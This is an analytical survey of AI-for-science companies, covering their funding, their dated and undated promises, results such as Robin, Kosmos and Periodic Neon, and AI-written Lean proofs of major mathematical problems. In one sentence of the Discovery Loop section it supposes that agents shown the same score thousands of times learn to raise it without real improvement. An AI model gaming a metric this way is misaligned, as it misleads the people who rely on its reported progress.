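Liam Fedus and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk founded Periodic Labs in May 2025. Fedus had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Çubuk had led GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and picked out 380,000 as likely to be stable. Periodic wants to go further than GNoME by making materials as well as predicting them, using AI scientists that control autonomous laboratories.

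Periodic Labs' first goal is a better superconductor. Superconductors carry electricity without losing any as heat, but the known ones work only when very cold, according to SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025). The founders want one that works above 200 kelvin (−73 °C), TBPN Digest's *Periodic Labs emerges from stealth to build AI scientists for materials discovery* (2025) reports. Maini puts the highest temperature reached so far at normal pressure at about 135 kelvin (−138 °C).

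Periodic's goal is an outcome measure and almost a good one, because any well-equipped physics laboratory could cool a sample and check. But it lacks a date and a pressure. Physicists already know of hydrogen-rich compounds that superconduct above 200 kelvin, but only at more than a million times atmospheric pressure, so a bet on the goal would need to specify normal pressure. The goal is still far clearer than building "scientific superintelligence", which is how Radical Ventures, one of the company's investors, describes Periodic's work in *Periodic Labs*.

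The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the $300 million round, and Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt also invested. Maini reports that the round valued Periodic at $1.3 billion. In March 2026 the company was reportedly in talks to raise another $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion, but nobody had confirmed the deal by June. On 21 September Maini's profile still listed $300 million in funding and 64 employees.

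In the first laboratory, a robot makes materials by mixing powders of existing ones in chosen proportions and heating them in a furnace until they react. This process can produce many superconductors and magnets, and Çubuk compares the dexterity it requires to that of airport coffee robots. Before anything goes into the furnace, the model reads the literature and runs quantum-mechanical simulations to narrow down the candidates. After the reaction, instruments measure the product, and the measurement corrects the model.

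The founders describe this as the method that produced ChatGPT, with one part replaced. To train ChatGPT, people compared pairs of answers, and a second model learned to predict which they would prefer. Training then adjusted the chatbot to raise its predicted score. Fedus says such a score captures style and intent but is not very sensitive to whether an answer is correct. Periodic replaces it with a score from an experiment, such as a test of whether a material superconducts.

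Gower's objection to reinforcement learning in science is fairly strong here. A chatbot can receive millions of scores in a day, but a powder has to spend hours in a furnace to produce one. Periodic's reply, in effect, is to choose cheap experiments and first use simulations to discard most of the bad ideas. The simulations need to be accurate, because a promising material that they wrongly reject never gets tested in the furnace.

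Periodic planned for its researchers to organise and guide the laboratory's experiments at first, and hoped that its AI systems would learn to run similar ones themselves, according to a New York Times report cited in ETCentric's *AI Startup Periodic Labs Raises $300M for Scientific Research*.

### The argument about missing data

Periodic's case for building a laboratory starts from the poor quality of published data. *Investing in Periodic Labs* (Midha, 2025) gives the example of formation enthalpy, the energy a compound releases or absorbs when it forms from its elements. Published values disagree so much that a model trained on them can't predict new compounds well. Midha led Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Periodic and so has a stake in the argument, but an independent chemist could check the disagreement by comparing published values for the same compound.

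Journals also leave out most failures. Suppose chemists try 1,000 recipes and 100 work, and journals publish 90 of the successes and 10 of the failures. A model trained on the journals would learn that 90% of recipes work, when only 10% do. It would also have hardly any examples of what goes wrong.

Fedus adds in Jiqizhixin's *ChatGPT Co-creator Liam Fedus* (2026) that two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions, and that papers often leave out crucial details of how a material was made. He contrasts this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which could draw on decades of carefully measured structures; nothing similar exists for most materials.

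A laboratory that recorded everything would capture the failures and most of the details that are otherwise missing. Periodic tried to do this by having its scientists wear cameras, but they disliked it, so the company settled on voice notes and uploaded laboratory notebooks.

Noise is harder to remove. If one furnace runs 20 degrees too hot, all the experiments in it will agree with each other, and the model will learn the wrong temperature with high confidence. Published data are messy partly because they come from many laboratories, but that variety also exposes errors peculiar to one laboratory. Periodic will still need outsiders to repeat its important results.

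Midha also claims that once you have made a material "you know definitively whether you were right". But a furnace often produces a mixture, and working out what is in it can be harder than making it. Berkeley's A-Lab had to withdraw some materials for lack of conclusive evidence.

### What Periodic has made

Periodic's first model, released in mid-September 2026, addresses this difficulty. Periodic Neon interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, the sets of peaks that appear when X-rays scatter off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal. Each crystal has its own pattern, but in a mixture the peaks overlap. Neon has about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Periodic trained it further on data from its own laboratory. It outperformed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark.

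The result gives some support to the claim that laboratory data are worth the expense. The evidence would be stronger if Periodic had also trained the same model on published patterns alone, to show how much the company's own data contributed. Testing Neon on patterns from someone else's instruments would also help, since a model may do well partly by fitting the quirks of the equipment that produced its training data.

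Neon is a tool for the analysis stage of research, not a new material. In June 2026, Maini attributed the company's rising valuation to early sales rather than a demonstrated scientific breakthrough. Periodic has not announced a superconductor since then.

Periodic sells to industry. At its launch it was helping a semiconductor manufacturer whose chips had trouble getting rid of heat, by training agents to help the manufacturer's engineers interpret their experimental data. Midha also mentions customers in space and defence. By March 2026 the company was reportedly earning revenue, which shows that some customers find the agents worth paying for. It would take a published temperature measurement to show that the chips run cooler, and chipmakers have little reason to release one.

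Periodic needs the industrial work and the superconductor work to help each other, and the founders acknowledge that whether they will is an open question. They don't know how well a model that has learned about superconductors will do on magnets, let alone on something as remote as fluid flow. Maini points out that if it does badly, Periodic will have to build a separate system for each kind of customer, which would take far more capital.

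### The promises and their dates

| Company | Promise | Kind of measure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lila | An AI that surpasses people at every step of the scientific method | Neither | None |
| Lila | Run the scientific method at the largest scale and speed | Activity | None |
| Lila | Run the Alewife factory 24 hours a day | Activity | None |
| Lila | Open offices in London and San Francisco | Neither | By March 2027 |
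| Lila and Amazon | Find materials that work in Amazon's own operations | Outcome | None |
| Amazon | Offer the Discovery Labs technology to other companies | Neither | 2027 |
| Periodic | A superconductor that works above 200 kelvin | Outcome | None |
| Periodic | AI systems that learn to run experiments themselves | Neither | None |
| Periodic | Shorten the research cycles of industrial customers | Activity | None |

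The only dated promises from Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs concern offices and a product launch, so forecasters who want to score either company on its science will have to set their own deadline.

### Whether the science needs years and hundreds of millions first

Both companies have a serious argument for spending the money before they have discoveries to show. Language models improved as they trained on more text, and their builders have now used most of the text on the internet. If scientific ability improves with data in the same way, somebody has to produce more experimental data, and robotic laboratories are expensive to build. Beam and Gómez-Bombarelli appeal to what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that general methods which benefit from more data and computing tend to beat specialised ones. Noubar Afeyan, Flagship's founder and Lila's chairman, makes the strongest version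 of the claim. He hypothesises that larger-scale experimentation will bring out new abilities and lead to discoveries that "remain hidden at smaller scales".

On this view, a small trial would prove nothing because the benefits appear only at scale. That could be true, but it also means the company can always blame an early failure on the laboratory being too small.

Periodic's founders describe the superconductor as the top of a tree of smaller goals, such as making materials automatically and identifying them automatically, each of which would be valuable by itself. They also want commercial work to pay for the science along the way.

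David Baker, a biochemist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins, has doubted that AI can make true breakthroughs without people. "More power to them, if they can do it," he said of Lila at its launch in March 2025, but it seemed "beyond anything I'm familiar with in scientific discovery". Baker has used AI to design proteins for years, so his doubt doesn't come from a dislike of the technology. It concerns full autonomy, which neither company has yet shown, and doesn't count against Lila's mRNA results.

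Maini worries about funding. Researchers have struggled with high-temperature superconductors for decades, autonomous laboratories are expensive to run, and each year without a clear result makes the next funding round harder to raise. He compares Periodic's reported $7 billion valuation with those of two listed companies that use computation to find drugs and materials. In June 2026, Recursion Pharmaceuticals was worth $1.7 billion on yearly revenue of $66 million, and Schrödinger was worth $1.1 billion on $256 million. The comparison shows that investors expect much more from Periodic than the stock market does from companies with established sales, but not whether those investors are right.

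Backers' reputations don't settle the matter either. Flagship created Moderna, but when Lila launched, another of its companies, Omega Therapeutics, was heading for bankruptcy.

Lila could test the argument about scale now, without waiting for a medicine. Its collection of tested sequences grew 17-fold in a year, from about 56,000 to 950,000. It could train one model on the earlier collection and another on the full one, then use both to design new sequences for a protein that neither has seen. An outside laboratory could measure the results without knowing which model produced each sequence. If the larger collection led to clearly better mRNA, that would be evidence for spending more. A small difference would suggest that the extra experiments added little. Periodic could run the same test with its diffraction data, and the test would cost either company very little compared with what it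 has raised.

### Other companies with similar plans

Larger and smaller companies are taking the same approach. The AI developer Anthropic has opened a laboratory near San Francisco where its Claude models will control robots, according to *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026). CuspAI, a British start-up, designs materials and tests them in simulation for customers that include the chip-equipment maker ASML, according to *AI material discovery startup CuspAI reportedly raising $400M round* (Deutscher, 2026). That funding round closed at $450 million a month later (Scott, 2026, *CuspAI Raises $450 Million At $2.6 Billion Valuation*). Maini considers Radical AI, which runs robotic laboratories in Brooklyn, the company most like Periodic.

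| Company | Aim | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automate some biology research with robots under Claude's control | Not disclosed | None from the laboratory by September 2026 |
| CuspAI | Design materials to a customer's specification | $450 million (July 2026) | Free simulation software that CuspAI says makes some tasks 49 times faster |
| Radical AI | Discover new materials, starting with alloys for defence | $55 million (July 2025) | A US Air Force contract to search for alloys for hypersonic flight |

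## FutureHouse, Edison Scientific and Discovery Loop: promises, money and results

FutureHouse, its company Edison Scientific and the start-up Discovery Loop began with software agents, whereas Lila and Periodic are building laboratories so that their AI systems can learn from experiments. The software agents read papers, analyse data and propose experiments, while people do the physical work or a program runs the tests. Starting this way costs less, but it limits the agents to existing data, tests that run on a computer, and experiments that someone agrees to do for them.

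### FutureHouse's ten-year goal

Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, in 2023. In *Announcing FutureHouse*, Rodriques (2023) gave it a ten-year mission to build "semi-autonomous AIs for scientific research", which sets a deadline of November 2033. He wanted every scientist to be able to do 10 or 100 times as many experiments and analyses by then. Like Kitano, he argued that biologists could no longer keep up with the papers in their own field.

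FutureHouse also planned its own laboratory for physical experiments. Rodriques thought human scientists working on real projects were the nearest thing to a standard, because science, unlike Go, has no rules or winner. FutureHouse kept a "Challenge Book" of tasks to track progress. An easy task was to design the short pieces of DNA needed for a routine cloning job, and a hard one was to explain why one cell in a dataset did not cluster with the others. In 2023 no AI system could do even the easiest. Dated results on these tasks would be a better guide to progress than the mission statement.

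Rodriques later described three waves to Nature. In the second, AI develops and evaluates its own hypotheses, and in the last, it works without a person. Scientific American reports that FutureHouse is aiming for the last wave. The mission is less ambitious, because a semi-autonomous system needs to reach only the second.

FutureHouse's first money came from philanthropy, mainly from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its undated talk slides, *Automating Scientific Discovery at Scale*, give the total as $35 million. In November 2025 the founders set up Edison Scientific to sell the technology. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) wrote that donations were the wrong way to pay for billing systems and customer support, and that executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had been in touch. Edison raised $70 million the following month, according to SiliconANGLE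 (2025). Together, the two sums are about a fifth of what Lila has raised. Rodriques and White run both organisations, with rules to manage the conflict of interest.

### Robin and a drug for blindness

Robin, FutureHouse's first system to combine several steps of research, coordinates three agents. Crow and Falcon search the literature, and Finch analyses data. A person types in the name of a disease. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the disease was dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments.

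Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked proposal concerned a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows debris. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make these cells swallow more, then drew on about 400 papers to suggest 30 existing drugs.

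Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, of which the language model judged 300. A standard formula turned its verdicts into a ranking:

chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

The program finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts, so a drug gains more by beating a strong rival than a weak one. FutureHouse had used experts' choices to write the judge's instructions, and about seven of the judge's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten. The ranking therefore measures how convincing a proposal looks to experts rather than how likely the drug is to work.

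People did the experiments on a standard line of human retinal cells. Robin's suggested method was to feed the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the staff used beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, because those were available. They gave the cells a drug, added the beads an hour later, waited three hours and measured each cell's glow. Finch's analysis showed that Y-27632, a compound that blocks the enzyme ROCK, made the cells swallow more beads. Earlier research had shown that Y-27632 restores the cells' ability to swallow material.

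Robin next proposed measuring gene activity in the treated cells. The staff did so, and Finch found that the compound tripled the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. Robin also suggested a second batch of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

It is uncertain how well ripasudil works even in cell culture. It raised swallowing 7.5-fold by Finch's analysis but only 1.75-fold by a human analysis of the same experiment. Ghareeb and colleagues describe one difference in method, a correction for background glow, which they call minimal, so it can't account for the gap. They present ripasudil's larger effect compared with Y-27632 as a sign that Robin refines its hypotheses, but they tested ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632 (100 micromolar against 20). They acknowledge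 that a definitive comparison would need more doses.

The number of treatments tested is also unclear. The preprint describes testing five in the first round and ten in the second, but its methods section lists enough drugs for 20. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) puts the first round at ten, which would bring the total to 20.

*Nature* published the work on 19 May 2026, a year after the preprint. The new version adds tests in retinal cells taken from human tissue and reports a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock. Ghareeb (2026) writes in *Robin* that nobody has given KL001 to people and that, as far as the team knows, nobody had proposed the mechanism before. KL001 may be the more original of the two findings, but it was already on the preprint's list of compounds, so it isn't evidence of what newer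 language models could do. Both drugs still need further laboratory tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Critics questioned whether the ripasudil proposal was new. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Tran in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. A 2017 review had discussed ROCK as a drug target for retinal diseases. FutureHouse replied that nobody, to its knowledge, had proposed ROCK blockers for the dry form of the disease. It also conceded that the finding was not a "move 37", a reference to a Go program's famous move, which no human expert expected. As with rentosertib, biologists already knew the target, but the proposed use was new.

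FutureHouse's claim about autonomy is harder to defend. Rodriques and colleagues wrote that people performed the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". But people also chose the disease, replaced the material in the test and wrote the detailed protocols, and Finch depended heavily on instructions from experts. Robin called its tools in almost the same order every time, so the developers replaced its free choice with a fixed script. This made the system more reliable, but it meant that people now decided the order. *The more you automate, the less you see* includes a survey table that gives Robin a tick for generating hypotheses, a dash for carrying out experiments and a cross for writing papers.

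### Kosmos: months of analysis in a day

Edison's system Kosmos, launched in November 2025, does no physical experiments. A scientist gives it a research objective and a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks in parallel, some searching papers and others analysing the data, and adds the results to a shared summary, which it uses to choose the next tasks. After up to 12 hours it writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or a piece of code. An average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, and at launch it cost $200.

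Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had experts check 102 statements from three reports. The experts had to reproduce each statement by their own analysis or find support in the literature, without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The published percentages match these counts:

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
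| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

Kosmos was weakest at interpretation, which matters most for discovery. The evaluators checked only 19 interpretive statements, so the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Each of Kosmos's discoveries rests on about 25 claims. At the overall error rate, about five would be wrong, and an expert has to find out which. The evaluators also complained that Kosmos makes claims that are too strong. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

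The group presents seven discoveries and describes four as new contributions to the literature. In its more detailed classification, the group counts only one as a discovery that people had not already made.

| Finding | What was new |
|---|---|
| Cooling a mouse's brain changes how it recycles the building blocks of DNA and RNA | Nothing: it matched a human result, unpublished at the time |
| Humidity during heating largely determines how well a type of solar cell works | The main result matched a human preprint, but Kosmos also found a link between solvent vapour and current, which the researchers confirmed |
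| Neurons in five species follow similar mathematical patterns of size and connection | Nothing: it matched a preprint that may have been in the training data, though older models gave the same result |
| A protein called SOD2 may protect the human heart from scarring | Support in humans for an idea from mouse studies; people who analysed the data separately agreed |
| A DNA variant may protect against diabetes by acting on the gene SSR1 | A proposed mechanism for a known association |
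| In Alzheimer's disease, the material around neurons declines after the protein tau builds up | The use of a standard statistical method to time the change |
| Ageing neurons lose proteins that keep an "eat me" signal hidden | The finding itself, which the people who collected the data had missed |

The last finding shows how Kosmos can revise a hypothesis without a laboratory. Its task was to explain why neurons in one part of the brain are especially vulnerable to ageing, using data from mice aged 6 to 28 months. Kosmos found that a gene called *Atp10a* was unusually active in these neurons but became less active with age. The gene makes a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fats on the inner side of the cell's membrane. Kosmos tested whether other flippases made up for the loss, and found that nine of them declined as well. It then proposed that one of the fats reaches the outside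 of the cell, where it prompts the brain's immune cells to engulf the neuron. As a check, it examined the immune cells and found that their genes for detecting and engulfing such cells had become more active.

The researchers saw the same pattern in another group's mouse data and a similar one in human Alzheimer's data. But all of this evidence concerns gene activity, so it doesn't show that the fat reaches the neurons' surface or that immune cells eat the neurons for that reason. A laboratory could measure the fat directly, then restore the flippases and see whether more neurons survive. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) said in *Kosmos* that such work was under way.

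They also warned that Kosmos "often goes down rabbit holes" and said that they often run it several times on the same objective. The seven discoveries are therefore a selection from an unknown number of runs. Two runs on the same data may not reach the same discovery, and rewording the objective can change the direction of the research.

Edison's best-known claim is that one run does six months of a scientist's work. The figure comes from seven scientists who had tried Kosmos and estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same findings. Their average was 6.14 months. Edison's second estimate allows 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each of 166 analyses:

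(1,500 × 0.25 hours + 166 × 2 hours) ÷ 174 working hours a month ≈ 4.1 months

This converts a count of activity into time, but a specialist who already knew the field wouldn't read 1,500 papers to answer one question. A third comparison is better because it starts from results. People had spent about four months on each of the three findings that Kosmos reproduced. None of the estimates subtracts the time experts need to check the reports. FutureHouse now says on its website, without these qualifications, that its AI scientist does in a day what takes human scientists six months.

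The seven-stage record for both systems is:

| Stage | Robin | Kosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Both: people named the disease, Robin chose the mechanism | People |
| Hypothesis | Machine | Machine |
| Design | Both: Robin outlined the tests, people worked out the details | Machine for the analyses; people had designed the original experiments |
| Physical execution | People | People, before the run |
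| Analysis | Both: Finch worked from experts' instructions | Machine, after people had prepared the data |
| Next step | Both: Robin proposed follow-ups, people decided when to stop | Machine during a run, people afterwards |
| Writing up | Both: Robin made the main figures, people wrote the paper | Both: Kosmos wrote reports, people chose the discoveries and wrote the paper |

On this record, FutureHouse reached a reasonable version of "semi-autonomous" by 2025, eight years early. That year, Rodriques and White wrote that they had expected even this to take a decade. The promise of 10 or 100 times as many experiments has less support. Kosmos can multiply the number of analyses a scientist does, but neither system makes physical experiments faster.

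### What Edison added in 2026

Edison's newer work is closer to engineering. Its staff directed Kosmos in building a model that reads diagrams of molecules in patents, which drug companies need to search. Edison calls the model state of the art and describes the work as an AI scientist "autonomously speeding up one small part of drug discovery". The word "autonomously" fits poorly with staff directing the work. Outsiders could still check how well the model works by testing it on patents it has not seen.

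In June 2026 Edison announced in a press release that it would work with Population Health Partners, a firm that builds biotechnology companies, to start new companies using Kosmos (Edison Scientific, 2026). The partnership gives Edison access to people who know how to take a drug through trials. It will provide evidence about Kosmos if one of the new companies publishes a drug target that Kosmos found and a laboratory confirms the target.

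### Discovery Loop and its 5,000 loops

Discovery Loop has more money than FutureHouse, Edison and Lila together. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with three other Google veterans, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. On 2 December, Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, announced a $1.2 billion round led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. The company has 43 people, so it raised about $28 million per person. It did not disclose a valuation, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, mentions reports in August of talks at around $10 billion.

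The company plans to have agents propose an experiment, run it, study the result and try again, with thousands of experiments going at once. They will start with the company's own machine-learning research and move on to problems such as better medicines and cheaper solar energy. The order makes sense because a machine-learning experiment is a program, so an agent can change the code, train a model and read off a score without anyone buying ingredients or fixing a robot. Zitnik notes that AI systems have improved on results that had stood for decades in fields where checking is this easy, such as mathematics. Medicines will be harder because feedback from biomedical tests is sparse, late and noisy.

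Dean reports that the company has run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents work on its models, its infrastructure and smaller problems that it will need to solve later. That is roughly 50 a day since August. OpenAI and Ginkgo completed six rounds of their protein experiment in six months. The count is good evidence that Discovery Loop has working software and that its agents can run many cycles quickly.

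A count of 5,000 loops isn't evidence of 5,000 improvements. Dean doesn't define a loop, which could be a single change to a line of code or a week of research. He also doesn't report how many loops produced a gain, how large the gains were, or who chose the goals. If each loop tested one change, none of the changes helped, and random variation made 5% of them look better, the company would still see 250 apparent improvements. Agents that see the same score thousands of times can also learn to raise it in ways that don't help with anything else.

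A more useful report would give the number of changes the company kept and their combined gain on a test the agents had never seen. It would also compare that gain with what human engineers achieved using the same computing power. Dean also says that productivity per person is at least ten times what the company's staff have seen elsewhere, based on "various metrics" that he does not name. He says the company has begun to share early results with a few other companies. It has published no scientific discovery, which is unsurprising after four months.

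### Agents first or laboratory first

The case for starting with agents is that much of what science needs may already be in the literature and in partly analysed datasets. Kosmos's flippase finding is an example. A company can also copy an agent at almost no cost and replace its language model when a better one appears. Robin used models from early 2025, so the same workflow might do much better today.

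Lila and Periodic would answer that published data are noisy and omit most failures, so an agent that relies on them will inherit their errors. An agent without a laboratory must also wait for someone else to test its ideas. If it produces hypotheses faster than people can check them, most of the extra ones are of no use.

The two approaches speed up different parts of the same job:

total time = thinking time ÷ speed-up from agents + testing time ÷ speed-up from robots

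If a project needs six months of thinking and six months of experiments, agents that cut the thinking to a day would shorten it from twelve months to just over six. Robots that made the experiments ten times as fast would alone shorten it to 6.6 months. With both, the project would take about 19 days. Companies that focus on agents and companies that focus on automated experiments therefore each have a strong reason to acquire what the other has. FutureHouse has had a laboratory from the start, and its ten-year vision includes humanoid robots that could run whole experiments, according to Asimov Press' *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*. Lila and Periodic train their own models. Some backers have paid for both approaches. Schmidt funds FutureHouse and invested in Periodic, and Radical Ventures invested in Periodic and Discovery Loop.

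The remaining disagreement is over whether good reasoning or good data is scarce. Building agents first would look like the better strategy if a system with no laboratory of its own could use existing data to pick ideas that later succeed in testing, and do so more reliably than experts. Edison could check this by giving Kosmos and a group of specialists the same ten datasets, asking each for its most promising claims, and having an outside laboratory test them all without knowing where they came from. A successful trial of ripasudil in dry macular degeneration would also support the agents-first approach, though one success could be luck. For Discovery Loop, the telling result would be a medicine or solar material that works outside the computer and was found with methods it had developed on machine-learning problems.

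The case for the laboratory-first approach would be stronger if a model trained on a company's own experiments beat the best general model when both had the same papers, tools and experimental budget. Periodic Neon beat GPT-6 Astra at reading X-ray patterns, which is early evidence of this kind, although Periodic wrote the test. A new superconductor from Periodic would support the bet on laboratory data only if a general model given the same number of furnace runs had failed to find it.

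## Results in mathematics and in tests of complete research projects

AI systems have made their greatest discoveries in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. In eleven weeks of autumn 2026, they proved three results that experts had sought for decades. Around the same time, several groups tested whether AI agents could carry out complete research projects in other fields. The results ranged from total failure to apparent parity with human researchers.

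### Three proofs

All three proofs exist in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians keep definitions and proved results in a shared library, Mathlib, so that later proofs can build on them. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where participants worked eight hours a day for a week to finish a Lean proof of a well-known theorem about primes. AI systems now write most such code. In early September Anthropic put the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and it "hardly caused a stir", according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

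The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, their combined running time was 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

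Credit for the idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In the seven-stage record, "hypothesis" would be "machine" on OpenAI's account and "both" on Buckmaster's. Computational Complexity notes that mathematicians have begun to post Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim a theorem before they write it up. A time-stamp can't settle this dispute, because it shows who finished first and not where the idea came from. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force (Terence Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*).

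**The Riemann hypothesis.** In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on a single line. If Riemann was right, mathematicians can predict how many primes lie below any given number with the smallest possible margin of error (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the hypothesis, along with a generalisation. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no paper, because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

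Alpöge contributed a great deal. By his own account, he combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and found the right analogy, and Claude then far outpaced him, partly in areas outside his expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between these months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

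Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof. The developers of Lean and Mathlib answered all four within a day, as ScienceNet's *Lean Community Certifies "AI Conquers the Riemann Hypothesis"* (2026) reports:

1. **Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?** It came straight from Mathlib, where experts had already reviewed it.
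2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and exported identical proof files.
3. **Does it prove that statement, and not one that somebody has quietly altered?** The developers wrote the statement out again in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed the match.
4. **Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through?** Several checkers that other people had written independently also accepted it.

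The fourth question matters because Lean's official kernel has had such a bug, which its developers fixed four hours after discovering it. Ifeng's *The Riemann Hypothesis Reaches Its Finale* (2026) reports how much data and time the extra checks required. The exported proof was 61.6 gigabytes. One independent checker accepted it in 27 minutes 42 seconds and another in 3 minutes 15 seconds.

Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations and on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a version about 220 times shorter, at 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it the next day.

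Understanding the proof has taken longer. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to it, but the guide's argument still rests on thirteen assumptions that it does not prove. The Clay Institute still lists the problem as unsolved, because its rules require formal publication and at least two years of scrutiny. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, also appeared online. Torres writes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

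**VP ≠ VNP.** This result concerns the cost of arithmetic. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second:

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

The determinant and the permanent of an *n* × *n* table are both sums of *n*! products, and they differ only in their signs. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products, but a method taught to first-year students gives its determinant with a few thousand multiplications. VP ≠ VNP implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, so no comparable shortcut exists.

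The question of whether VP equals VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that they are not equal, both with Lean versions, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called this the most important complexity result of the year, "for now".

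| Result | Who chose the problem | What people contributed | Check on the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Mathematicians posed it and OpenAI took it up | Disputed: possibly the method | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann posed it and Alpöge took it up | The starting ideas and months of guidance | Lean, with several independent kernels |
| VP ≠ VNP | Computer scientists posed it and two companies took it up | The question; AI wrote the proofs | Lean |

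### Whether the proofs meet the Nobel Turing Challenge

The challenge is to develop AI scientists that autonomously make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the prize can't settle whether a mathematical result meets the goal. But King's restatement of the target, written a few weeks before the Navier–Stokes proof, includes discoveries that hold up under either proof or experiment.

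The high rank of the results is hard to dispute, since two of the three answer Millennium Prize problems. The verification is also far stronger than anything a Nobel committee normally sees, and success on three unrelated problems partly meets King's criterion of repeatability.

The doubts concern autonomy and explanation. People had posed all three questions and made them famous decades earlier, so no machine had to recognise that they mattered. King says people are still better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. Kitano's second goal also requires the AI scientist to explain why a discovery matters and how it was reached, and 17 million lines of code without a paper don't meet that requirement. A stricter critic could add that mathematics isn't science in the required sense. King treats automated mathematics as a related tradition because mathematicians establish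 claims by proof rather than physical experiment.

The Navier–Stokes result meets the challenge if all it requires is a Nobel-level discovery from a largely autonomous system, provided OpenAI's account of the method's origin is right. The VP ≠ VNP result probably meets it too. The Riemann proof is a weaker case because Alpöge supplied much of the direction. None of the three meets the more demanding version, in which a system picks its own topics, explains its results and keeps making major discoveries.

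### What cheap and certain checking is worth

The same kind of system would have made much slower progress on a disease or a superconductor, because each test takes longer.

| Candidate | Test | Time | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Independent Lean checkers | 3 to 28 minutes | Whether anyone can understand the proof |
| New materials from Berkeley's A-Lab | Robots make and measure them | 17 days for 41, or about 10 hours each | Whether each material is new, and what it is; the group later withdrew five |
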